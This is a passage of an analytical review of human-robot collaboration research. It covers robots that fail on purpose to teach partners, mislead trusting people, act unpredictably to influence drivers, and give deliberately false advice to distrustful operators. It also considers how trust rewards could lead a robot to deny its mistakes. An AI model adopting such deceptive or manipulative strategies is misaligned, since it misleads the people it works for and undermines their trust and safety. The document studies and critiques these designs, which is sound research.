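A person and a robot clear the same table several times. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot can put two bottles in a red one. The robot has two weaknesses that the person does not know about. It cannot tell where a green bin stands, so when it reaches for the nearer bottle, it pushes the green bin and knocks the blue bin and its cups off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle when that bottle is full of water. The person could move a bin and empty the bottle, but she has no reason to do either until she has seen the robot fail.

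The payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

| | She clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both players receive this same payoff, so they can disagree only about what the payoffs are. The robot knows the true matrix, while the person has her own version, which may be wrong. In each round, the robot first picks a row. She then picks the column that pays most in that row, using the true payoffs if she has learned them and her own version otherwise. Each time the robot plays a row she has not learned, she learns its true payoffs with probability $\alpha$, and she learns nothing about the other rows.

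### Who learns what, and when

The model comes in three versions:

- **Learning from the robot's move.** She learns before she makes her own move. Her response in that round then shows the robot whether she has learned.
- **Learning from the result, visibly.** She learns only after she has acted and seen what happened. The robot finds out before the next round, for instance by asking her.
- **Learning from the result, out of sight.** The robot has to infer whether she has learned from what she does the next time it plays that row.

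When the robot cannot observe whether she has learned a row, each row has three possible conditions. She has not learned it, may have learned it, or has certainly learned it. With $m$ rows there are $3^m$ possible states, which is 27 for the table above and about 3.5 billion for twenty rows. One "may have learned" condition is enough because a wrong response shows that she had not learned the row before, so the chance that she has learned it now is $\alpha$ again, however many times the robot has tried.

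If the robot can see whether she has learned, each row has only two conditions, but that still leaves $2^m$ states. Nikolaidis and colleagues achieve the main reduction by proving that once she has learned a row, the robot should play the best row she knows in every remaining round. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best plan left a known row late in the game to try a more rewarding unknown one. Teaching a row is worth more when more rounds remain in which to use it, so the robot would have done better to try the unknown row a round earlier, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was best.

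The robot therefore has to plan only for the case in which she has learned nothing yet. Let $V_n$ be the best expected total in that case with $n$ rounds left, $C_k$ what row $k$ pays before she learns it, and $R_k$ what it pays afterwards. When she learns from the result and the robot can see it,

$$V_n = \max_k \big[\, C_k + \alpha\,(n-1)\,R_k + (1-\alpha)\,V_{n-1} \,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

This takes one comparison of $m$ rows per round, so the work grows with $m$ times the number of rounds, and twenty rows over ten rounds need about 200 evaluations. (The published pseudocode credits a learned row with one round too few, apparently by a slip.)

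### When an early failure pays

Suppose row A yields 5 every round, while row B yields 0 until the person has learned it and 10 afterwards. The probability $\alpha$ that the person learns after the robot tries B is 0.5. Over three rounds, always playing A earns 15. If the robot tries B first, it earns nothing in the first round. Half the time the person learns, and the last two rounds earn 20 in total. Otherwise, the robot returns to A and earns 10 over those rounds. On average, this plan earns 15, the same as always playing A.

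| Rounds left | Always play A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 31.25 |

An early failure can be worth its cost only if enough rounds remain. In this example, trying B costs $R_A - C_B$ now and, with probability $\alpha$, gains $R_B - R_A$ in each later round, so it pays when

$$n > 1 + \frac{R_A - C_B}{\alpha\,(R_B - R_A)}$$

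The right-hand side is 3 here. If the person learned only a quarter of the time, it would be 5.

These are averages, and the robot is indifferent to risk. Over four rounds, trying B once earns 30 if she learns and 15 if she does not, so half of all teams end up worse off than if the robot had stuck to A. Suppose a search drone loses contact behind a ridge unless the coordinator has posted a radio relay. Early in a three-day search, letting it lose contact once might be a tolerable way to teach her this, but with an hour of daylight left it would be a bad gamble. In either case, the aid could just tell her that the drone needs a relay.

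### The experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 60 people on a university campus, and each cleared the table three times with a robot. Some worked with a robot that planned with the model above, and others with one that assumed a single round could teach the person the whole matrix, whichever row the robot played. The researchers also varied the information the robot received. For some participants, an experimenter asked after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed the answer into the planner. For the rest, the robot had to infer the answer.

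Both planners set $\alpha$ at 0.9. When it had to infer what the person had learned, the row-by-row robot went for both bottles in all three rounds, although it would probably score 0 in the first. By the payoffs above, its expected scores were 0, 3.6 and 3.96, a total of 7.56. The other robot took the nearer bottle first and then went for both, because its planner predicted that taking the nearer bottle would score 1 and teach just as much. That planner predicted a total of 8.56, whereas the row-by-row model predicts 4.6 for the same plan. People who had seen the blue bin fall had learned to move a bin, and six of the ten did not empty the bottle in the second round.

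Teams with the row-by-row robot scored 42% more on average when the robot had to infer its partner's learning and 52% more when the experimenter asked about it. The difference between asking and inferring was not significant. In the model, asking raises the best expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

After the first failure, 73% of people emptied the bottle, somewhat below the model's estimate of 90%, though everyone did by the third round. They also had help from the experimenter, who told them when the robot stopped that it had failed, passed on an error message about motor torque and briefly explained what torque depends on. The experimenter could also have told people at the start that the robot cannot lift a full bottle, and a team that knew everything could score 4 in every round, but no group got that explanation in advance.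 The experiment is good evidence that a planner with a better model of learning beats one with a worse model, but it does not show that deliberate failure is a good way to teach.

The researchers also simulated games of different lengths, with 1,000 random payoff matrices for each length and 100 runs per matrix. The two planners tied in one-round games, where learning cannot help. The row-by-row planner did better over a wide range of longer games, but its lead shrank in very long ones because the simulated people eventually learned everything. The simulated people learned row by row, so that planner was expected to do at least as well as the other.

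### Following the robot's whole strategy

The weaker planner's assumption comes from the bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*. In this model the person follows one of a few complete strategies and does not learn payoffs. She looks back over the last $k$ steps to see which strategy the robot has mostly followed, and switches to it with probability $\alpha$, which measures her willingness to adapt. The robot is not given $\alpha$ at the start, so it has to estimate it from her responses, much as other planners estimate trust.

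Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested the model online with 69 people. A person and a robot had to turn a table to get it through a door. They could turn it either way, but the robot's sensor had a clear view of the door in only one direction. If the two chose opposite directions, the table did not move. At first, the robot kept choosing the direction that gave it the clear view. If the person kept choosing the other, the robot inferred that the person would not adapt and switched to that direction.

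With this robot, 57% of people switched to the better direction, compared with 26% with a robot that had first learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. People also rated it as more trustworthy than a robot that never gave way, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The researchers steered participants towards the worse direction and dropped those who preferred the better one anyway, so the percentages apply only to people who started by disagreeing with the robot.

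In a pilot with 30 people and a memory length of $k = 1$, the person and the robot switched directions back and forth in 23% of cases, like pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. When the person returned to her first choice, the robot mistook this for a sign that she was adapting to it. Setting $k$ to 3 let the robot recognise that she was unwilling to adapt.

Giving way lowers performance. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises a similar experiment with an assistive arm that people steered by joystick. An arm that always ignored the user reached the better goal every time, but users trusted it less.

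### When the person does not know what the robot wants

The table-clearing robot teaches its partner something true, and both of them gain. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a robot whose goal differs from the person's. The robot knows both goals. The person knows only her own and has to work out the robot's from what it does. Losey and Sadigh compare four ways for the robot to model her:

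- **Informed (Nash).** The robot acts as if she already knew its goal, so it never tries to influence what she thinks.
- **Persuadable (optimistic).** The robot assumes that it can make her believe it has any goal it likes.
- **Rational (Bayesian).** She knows that the robot is planning around her beliefs and allows for this when she interprets its actions.
- **Trusting.** She learns from the robot's actions but takes them at face value, as if it had no thought of influencing her.

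In the example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, and they cannot carry at the same time. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. A player's payoff is the final number of plates minus an effort penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squares of the number of plates that player carries in each round, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot or 0.25 for the person. In the last two rows of the table, the person starts out fairly sure that carrying takes the robot little effort, which is true.

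| Robot's model of the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Persuadable | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings one plate. The trusting person concludes that plates are hard for it to carry, so she fetches the next two herself. The robot gains 0.4 from this and she loses 2. The table ends up with three plates when it could have had four.

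The same trick works even on the rational person if she starts out thinking that any effort cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, because a robot with a high effort cost would bring just one plate. In this example, she needs some prior knowledge of the robot as well as suspicion to avoid being fooled.

Misleading a person does not always hurt her. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table to a goal. The robot's best plan with a trusting person was to pull the table the wrong way at first, which convinced her that the robot cared little about the goal, so she took over. Both had lower costs than under the informed or persuadable model. Losey and Sadigh call this misleading, but their simulated person initially guessed that the robot's cost of effort was about 0.1 when it was about 5, so at least part of the change in her belief was a correction. When the simulated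 person did not learn from the robot's actions at all, the wasted pulling could leave the robot worse off than under the simpler models.

They then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a keyboard, in five trials with each of two robots. The first robot always helped to keep the pendulum upright. The second followed a simple rule that was only inspired by the trusting model, and tipped the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over. People worked significantly more with the second robot, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, but they agreed less that the second one wanted the pendulum upright (3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first).

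That last answer, which Losey and Sadigh treat as a mistake, was partly right. The robot's goal included keeping the pendulum upright, but it also earned a reward for making the person do the balancing, so people had reason to suspect it of having a different goal. Losey and Sadigh have rehabilitation in mind, where a machine that helps too much gives the patient too little exercise. A patient might well agree to use such a robot if asked.

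### Influence that wears off

A person who deals with the same robot many times gets a chance to see through it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car that treated every encounter as a fresh leader-follower game. The car was the leader and earned its reward by slowing the driver down. In 36 encounters each, 45 people online and 10 at a steering wheel yielded at first and then learned to ignore the car or get past it. (Online, the change was not significant at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place.)

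Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is a planner that accounts for people changing how they respond. In practice, it kept its influence by being harder to predict. In one study, 11 people crossed paths with a drone 25 times under each of two controllers. The leader-follower drone always gave way at the same distance. The drone using the new planner sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, and it had to back off for significantly less time. In a driving study with 20 people, the new planner kept slowing drivers down over 30 encounters in each of two road settings, and participants rated it as less predictable than the planners it was compared with.

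Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, a paper from July 2026, try to keep the influence without losing so much trust. Their car has to merge in front of the same driver again and again. It estimates two things about her: how she is driving at the moment, and her slower-moving belief about whether it will yield. Among the manoeuvres that are safe and get the job done, it then minimises

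$$\beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

The influence cost is low when she is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when she is sure. The adaptive version switches between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ from one encounter to the next. It tries to influence her if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if she seems to expect it to yield. Otherwise, it acts predictably.

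The comparison with leader-follower cars was run only in simulation, over 30 runs of 20 merges. The standard leader-follower car merged well at first, but the simulated driver grew more aggressive and blocked it. The adaptive car held the driver back significantly more than the standard one. A leader-follower car with an added reward for keeping the driver uncertain held her back even more. It did as well as BAIT set to pure influence, so BAIT's advantage must come from trust.

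Thirty people then drove against three versions of BAIT, with 20 merges each. These are the median ratings out of 7:

| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Always predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Always influencing | 2 | 2 |

The adaptive car held drivers back significantly more than the predictable one, and did not differ significantly from the pure-influence car in this respect. It kept some of the trust that the pure-influence car lost, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. Mun and colleagues used their pure-influence car in place of a leader-follower car in this study, because the two had performed similarly in simulation. They also tested the adaptive version on a real vehicle, which merged ahead of a human driver over ten repeated encounters.

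In simulation, Mun and colleagues tested a predictable, assertive car that the driver could be sure would not yield. It held her back no better than a predictable car that gave way, and they conclude that influence comes from unpredictability. This result deserves more suspicion because they had programmed the simulated driver to turn aggressive whenever she stayed certain for long enough about whether the car would yield, even if she was certain it would not. Real drivers who know that a car will pull in might let it in. If so, a car could be both honest and effective, but nobody has tested the predictable, assertive car on people.

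### Informing a partner and exploiting one

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, write that critics can call deliberate unpredictability "a form of strategic dishonesty". They propose that an autonomous car commit to a public rule for how often it will nudge forward at a junction when it plans to go and how often when it plans to stop. Drivers know the rule and draw their own conclusions from whether the car nudges forward, but only as far as they trust it. A driver with trust $\theta$, between 0 and 1, puts weight $\theta$ on what this signal implies and $1-\theta$ on what she believed before.

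No signal can therefore influence a driver whose trust is too low. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the car will go. With their payoffs, and taking the loss from driving recklessly into its path as 2, she would change her mind at 50%. Even a signal that proved the car was going would sway her only if $\theta$ were at least 0.29. In simulation, the scheme eliminated collisions, but Peng and colleagues assumed that the car knows each driver's trust.

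A textbook example that they repeat shows that influence can do harm even when it is open. A prosecutor wants convictions, the judge wants to be right, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so a judge who breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour convicts 60% of all defendants. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone.

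So it is not enough to ask whether the person knows how the robot chooses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four things to look at: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A case can raise concerns on some of these and not others. The table-clearing robot fails on purpose without saying so, which is covert, but the person learns something true and her payoff rises. The prosecutor hides nothing but leaves the judge no better off. The plate-carrying robot does badly on all four.

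A fair test compares the person's payoff with what she would get if the robot plainly told her what it knows. By this test, the table-clearing robot informs her, though clumsily, and the plate-carrying robot exploits her. The unpredictable cars are harder to judge. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves the person less informed than another available action would, and a car that yields unpredictably comes close to this. Mun and colleagues reasonably argue that drivers take advantage of a car that always gives way. That defence works for a car that is only trying to take its turn to merge, but it is much weaker for Sagheb and colleagues' car, which earned its reward by slowing the other driver down.

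A shared payoff does not guarantee honesty. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a robot with the same payoff as its partner fumbled bottles it could easily lift so that she would not trust it with the glass. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes a classification of robot deception in which this counts as internal state deception, or lying about the robot's own capabilities. The person gains on average, as long as she never finds out. If she does, she may stop believing that the robot's failures are real, even when they are. The table-clearing model cannot represent this loss of trust, because once a person in it has learned a row from what she saw, she never doubts it afterward.

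## A scouting robot whose advice may be followed, ignored or reversed

A person who has lost trust in a robot can ignore its advice and decide for herself, or do the opposite of what it recommends. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated both responses in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot that expected a distrustful person to do the opposite gave her false advice, which kept her distrustful.

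### The mission and the trust count

In the simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether she should wear protective gear, which is heavy and slows her down. She decides, goes in and finds out whether there was a threat. Apart from the robot's advice she has only an intelligence report on each site, which is less accurate than the scan. These are the losses:

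| | She wears the gear | She goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Health 1, time 300 | Health 100, time 50 |
| No threat | Health 0, time 250 | Health 0, time 30 |

The robot multiplies health and time losses by their weights and tries to keep the total low over the whole mission.

The robot also estimates her trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown proportion using two running counts. The rule comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). The count $\alpha$ records good experiences with the robot, and $\beta$ records bad ones. Average trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In the scouting mission, each success adds 10 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 20 to $\beta$, because failures affect trust more than successes do. If $\alpha$ is 50 and $\beta$ is 100, trust is 0.33. A success would raise it to 0.375, and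 a failure would lower it to 0.29. As the counts grow, each new result changes the average less.

The advice counts as a success if it recommends gear and she finds a threat, or if it recommends no gear and she finds none. This standard is harsh because threat levels in the simulation are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even a robot that knew every level exactly and always based its advice on the more likely outcome would be wrong a quarter of the time, and her trust in it would settle at 0.6. Her trust in a robot that was right less than two thirds of the time would settle below 0.5.

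### Ignoring advice and reversing it

In both models, the operator follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her average trust. In the ignoring model, which Guo, Shi and Yang call disuse, she otherwise uses her own judgement and wears the gear with a probability equal to the threat level in the intelligence report. In the reversing model, she otherwise does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

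Suppose the scan shows a 90% chance of a threat. With weights chosen for illustration, 10 for health and 1 for time, the expected costs are

$$\text{gear: } 0.9(310) + 0.1(250) = 304 \qquad \text{no gear: } 0.9(1050) + 0.1(30) = 948$$

She should clearly wear the gear. But suppose that her trust is 0.3 and that she reverses advice she does not follow. The expected cost then depends on what the robot recommends:

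$$\text{recommends gear: } 0.3(304) + 0.7(948) \approx 755$$
$$\text{recommends no gear: } 0.3(948) + 0.7(304) \approx 497$$

The false advice protects her better. Guo, Shi and Yang's own weights (1 for health and 0.2 for time) give smaller numbers but the same ranking.

False advice also makes her trust the robot less, because nine times out of ten there is a threat and she sees that the advice was wrong. If her counts were 45 and 105, that failure lowers her trust from 0.30 to 0.26. At the next site like this one, the cost is about 474 with false advice and about 778 with honest advice, so the robot has even more reason to mislead her. An honest robot would need six successes in a row to raise her trust to 0.5. If all 15 sites held threats, the total cost would be about 10,200 with consistently honest advice and about 6,600 with consistently false advice.

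For this robot, a person who never trusts it is as useful as one who always does, because it can get either to wear the gear. The worst case is trust of 0.5, where its advice makes no difference to the expected cost. Guo, Shi and Yang also found that the value of trust was almost symmetrical around this point. Near the middle, the robot tended to favour lowering the person's trust, because failures change trust faster than successes.

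If the robot always recommends the opposite of the action it calculates to be best, and the operator always reverses the recommendation, each is playing a best response to the other. They have settled on a code in which the words have swapped meanings, but the operator doesn't know it is a code. If she starts to trust the robot again, or if a colleague who trusts it hears the same advice, that person will face a threat unprotected.

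A person who ignores some advice but never reverses it gives the robot no such incentive. If the intelligence report puts the threat at 60%, her own judgement leads to an average loss of about 562. At a trust of 0.3, the average loss is about 484 with honest advice and about 678 with false advice. False advice hurts her when she follows it and has no effect when she ignores it. It also lowers her trust, which makes the robot less useful later.

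This depends on the robot's scan being better than her judgement. When Guo, Shi and Yang made the robot plan as if the intelligence report were correct, it preferred her to decide for herself and valued low trust more than high trust. Such a robot might give bad advice in order to be ignored, much as the robot in Chen and colleagues' simulation fumbled bottles so that its partner would take over handling the glass.

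*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a later paper on the same trust model, uses a version of the ignoring model in which the person usually picks whatever she expects to be best by her own priorities. It reports that this removes the manipulation as long as the person and the robot have the same values. If their values differ, a robot that gives speed more weight than she does could win her trust with cautious advice early on, then use that trust to get her to take risks.

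### A reward for gaining trust

Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy is to pay the robot for gaining trust:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{A}_k)$$

Here $R_m(k)$ is the mission reward at site $k$. The last factor is 1 if the advice matches what she finds, and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\lambda(k)$ is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. Under the paper's weights, choosing the wrong gear at a site with a 90% threat loses about 40 points, so the bonus is substantial at first.

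With the bonus, a robot that expected the person to reverse its advice gave honest advice in most situations with several sites left, even if trust started slightly below 0.5. At the last site, it still gave false advice to a distrustful person, because almost no bonus was left to earn.

The researchers then ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of robot and person. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus never cost the mission more than three points. The table gives the average mission cost when trust started at 0.33 and the robot's scan was accurate:

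| Robot expects her to | She actually | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse advice | Reverses it | 768 | 833 |
| Reverse advice | Ignores it | 809 | 763 |
| Ignore advice | Reverses it | 878 | 877 |
| Ignore advice | Ignores it | 711 | 713 |

If she does reverse advice and the robot expects this, the bonus raises the mission's cost by about 8%. The bonus helps when the robot wrongly expects reversal, lowering the cost from 809 to 763. But a robot with the correct model achieves 711 without any bonus, so the bonus removes less than half of the cost added by the wrong model.

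A designer will rarely know which kind of person the robot will meet. By these figures, assuming reversal lowers the average cost only if more than about 47% of distrustful people reverse advice. Below that share, the robot should assume its advice will be ignored. Adding the bonus to a robot that assumes reversal never gives the lowest average cost, whatever the share.

The better argument for the bonus is about long-term use. Guo, Shi and Yang worry that manipulation will eventually lead people to stop using the robot, which a 15-site mission can't capture. If they are right, trust has a value that the mission reward omits, and the bonus corrects the robot's objective. A more direct correction would be to require the robot to recommend whatever it thinks the person should do. A robot that predicts its advice will be ignored already does nearly this. When the person actually reverses advice,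 that robot's honesty lowers the reward by 110 points, from 878 to 768.

### How often people do the opposite

So a lot depends on how common reversal is. Guo, Shi and Yang support their reversing model with research on reverse psychology, but that research is about people who use the tactic on others and does not establish how often anyone falls for it.

The best evidence that people sometimes reverse advice comes from marketing. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), 130 students chose among four invented granola bars, two of them clearly better than the others. When a health magazine recommended against one of the better bars, 93% chose that bar, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. The same recommendations from a stranger in a shopping-mall taste test made no significant difference (59% and 60%). In a second experiment with 90 students, 95% of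 those who thought they might receive the bar they picked chose the one an expert had warned against, compared with 44% of those who expected a random bar.

This is reversal, but it does not fit the model well. The students reversed advice from the credible source and ignored the source without expertise, whereas the model attributes reversal to low trust. They also moved towards a bar they already had good reason to like, and 124 of the 130 students in the first experiment chose one of the two better bars whatever the advice. A person who already wants to wear the gear might well insist on it when a robot tells her not to. The reversing model also requires her to take the gear off because a robot she distrusts recommended wearing it, which seems much less likely.

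Other studies mostly find that people move towards advice, if only a little. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employed adults in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products and then saw an AI's recommendation. Afterwards, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, so at most about 4% of all participants moved away from it. However, they had no particular reason to distrust the AI. More relevant to distrust, *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which even persistently bad advice shifted people's numerical estimates about 10% of the way towards it, compared with almost 50% for advice they considered perfect. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets moved towards a robot's advice on a moral dilemma about as much as towards a human's.

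The closest evidence comes from a similar search task in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 students searched simulated sites with an aid whose priorities often differed from theirs. On average, the students rated their trust in the aid at 0.42 out of 1 but took the recommended action at 28 of 40 sites. If they had followed the advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise reversed it, the expected figure would be about 17. A model in which they otherwise ignored the advice and used their own judgement fits the data if that judgement matched the advice about half the time. The comparison is rough because a trust rating on a slider is not a probability of following advice.

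None of this suggests that nearly half of distrustful people habitually reverse advice. I therefore think the manipulation results mainly from a wrong model of the operator, which the bonus partly compensates for.

The only trial of the bonus with people could not settle this. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people each search 100 houses with an aid that combined the reversing model with a trust bonus. The Beta rule predicted their trust ratings with a typical error of about 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers sorted people into three groups: those whose trust followed the rule, "oscillators" whose trust rose and fell, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low. The two operator models differ most for the disbelievers, but the paper does not report whether they reversed advice. The trial also had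 no comparison group without the bonus.

### What a reward for trust encourages

A bonus for trust can distort advice even if the operator model is right, because people judge advice by how it turned out. If the scan shows a 30% chance of a threat, the illustrative weights give an expected loss of 268 with the gear and 336 without it, so the robot should recommend the gear. But 70% of the time the operator will find nothing and conclude that the robot wasted her time. The bonus therefore gives the robot an incentive to recommend going without the gear.

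Guo, Shi and Yang's simulation could hardly reveal this problem, because with their weights the two aims conflict only when the threat is between about 47% and 50%. The gear is worth wearing above the lower figure, and recommending it is more likely than not to look right above the higher one.

The problem appears in a simulation by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. When the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though they had the same priorities. The robot recommended protection against possible danger, and the simulated person trusted it less whenever no danger appeared.

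A robot can also protect its reputation after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated from an experiment that a long explanation worked best for repairing trust that was already low, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. If a robot's reward for being trusted were large enough and denial were one of its options, it would have a reason to deny its mistakes.

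In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a robot that pursued only trust scored worse than one that pursued the team's reward, and its first move helps explain why. It reached for the wine glass, which it would probably drop. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was most likely to stop the robot before she could see it fail. If she let it go ahead, an early failure would reduce her trust less than a later one, because in their data trust fell further the higher it had been. Both reasons for starting with the glass concern trust rather than clearing the table. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with the lowest trust was the most productive, and an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. This too is a simulation, so it illustrates that a team can perform well with low trust and badly with high trust, but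 not how often this happens.

### An aid that adopts the operator's priorities

A designer can have the aid learn what the operator cares about instead of rewarding it for trust. The aid in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* estimated how much each person valued health compared with time. It started with a range of possible weights for health and time. Each time the person accepted or rejected a recommendation, it raised the probability of the weights that made that choice more likely.

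At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and the aid recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it cost 5 points of health. Each participant completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each of three aids:

- **The non-learner** assumed that the person had the same priorities as the aid.
- **The non-adaptive learner** estimated her priorities and used them to predict her behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own.
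- **The adaptive learner** estimated her priorities and gave advice based on them.

The first experiment had 30 participants, and the aids started from an estimate of typical priorities drawn from earlier participants, which leaned towards protecting health. In the second experiment, with 24 participants, the aids started with no information about priorities. These are the averages:

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
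|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical priorities known** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations taken (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Priorities unknown** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations taken (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the aids started with no information, adapting significantly raised trust and the number of recommendations people followed, and it lowered their workload. When the aids already knew typical priorities, adapting made no significant difference to any of these. In this case, people were less willing to rely on the adaptive aid in future than on the non-learner (3.70 compared with 4.34 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict. A sensible default may therefore do as well as personal adaptation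 when users are as similar as these participants, who were all students at one university.

Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the score weighted health and time by each participant's own stated priorities. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, which reports the second experiment again, offers the plausible explanation that people made similar choices with all three aids because the display usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive aid therefore learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

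The extra seven agreements are therefore weak evidence of reliance. Heintzman and Williams's aid repeats the operator's predicted choice to win her trust, and the adaptive aid may have had much the same effect by more honest means. Neither experiment recorded what people intended to do before they saw the advice, so we can't count how often the advice changed a decision.

The same difficulty affects attempts to infer trust from behaviour. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing how well people's trust matches an AI's abilities, still uses a Beta distribution, but the behavioural part of its estimate counts how often the person accepts or rejects advice. A person who accepted 28 of 40 recommendations would score about 0.69 from a neutral start, but the students who did so with the non-learner in the second experiment rated their trust at 0.42. Trust may also predict behaviour only weakly. Chen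 and colleagues fitted two models to data from 222 people. The model in which trust affected the decision to step in had more parameters, but fitted only slightly better than the one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4).

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for enough trust to do the task, and reducing trust when the robot is becoming a poor match for that task. They also suggest lowering the amount of trust a task requires, for example by giving people more control over the robot or, similarly, by having the robot ask a person for help. The scouting robot could lower the trust required by reporting the threat level and letting the operator choose the gear. She might not believe the reported level, but she could not simply do the opposite, as she could with a recommendation.

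## A robot that asks its supervisor for help

A robot needs less of its supervisor's trust when it asks her for help, because she then does the task herself. In *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) worked out when a robot should ask. Their simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watches a camera feed. For each object, the robot either tries to collect it or asks for help. If it asks, she steers the arm with a joystick and collects the object. If it tries, she can let it continue or take over. Together, these choices allocate each object to the robot or the supervisor.

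### Who should collect the object

The supervisor and the robot share one score:

| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot attempts and succeeds | 3 |
| The robot asks and the supervisor collects the object | 1 |
| The robot attempts and the supervisor takes over | 0 |
| The robot attempts and fails | −4 |

Let $p$ be the robot's chance of success and $q$ the chance that the supervisor takes over. An attempt that she lets proceed is worth $3p - 4(1-p) = 7p - 4$ on average. Since a takeover is worth nothing, the robot's two options compare as follows:

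$$\text{attempt: } (1-q)(7p-4) \qquad \text{ask: } 1$$

Once the robot has started an attempt, the supervisor gains by letting it proceed if $7p - 4$ is above 0, which means $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%. Asking for help is worth 1, so even if she never takes over, the robot should start an attempt only when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Robot's chance of success | Her best response to an attempt | Robot's best choice | Who should collect |
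|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Take over | Ask | Supervisor |
| 57% to 71% | Let it proceed | Ask | Supervisor |
| Above 71% | Let it proceed | Attempt | Robot |

Between the two thresholds, the robot's first move determines who does the task. At a 65% chance of success, an attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.55, which is less than the team would get if the robot asked for help. But if the robot chooses to attempt the task anyway, the supervisor should let it try, even though she has final authority, because taking over would score 0.

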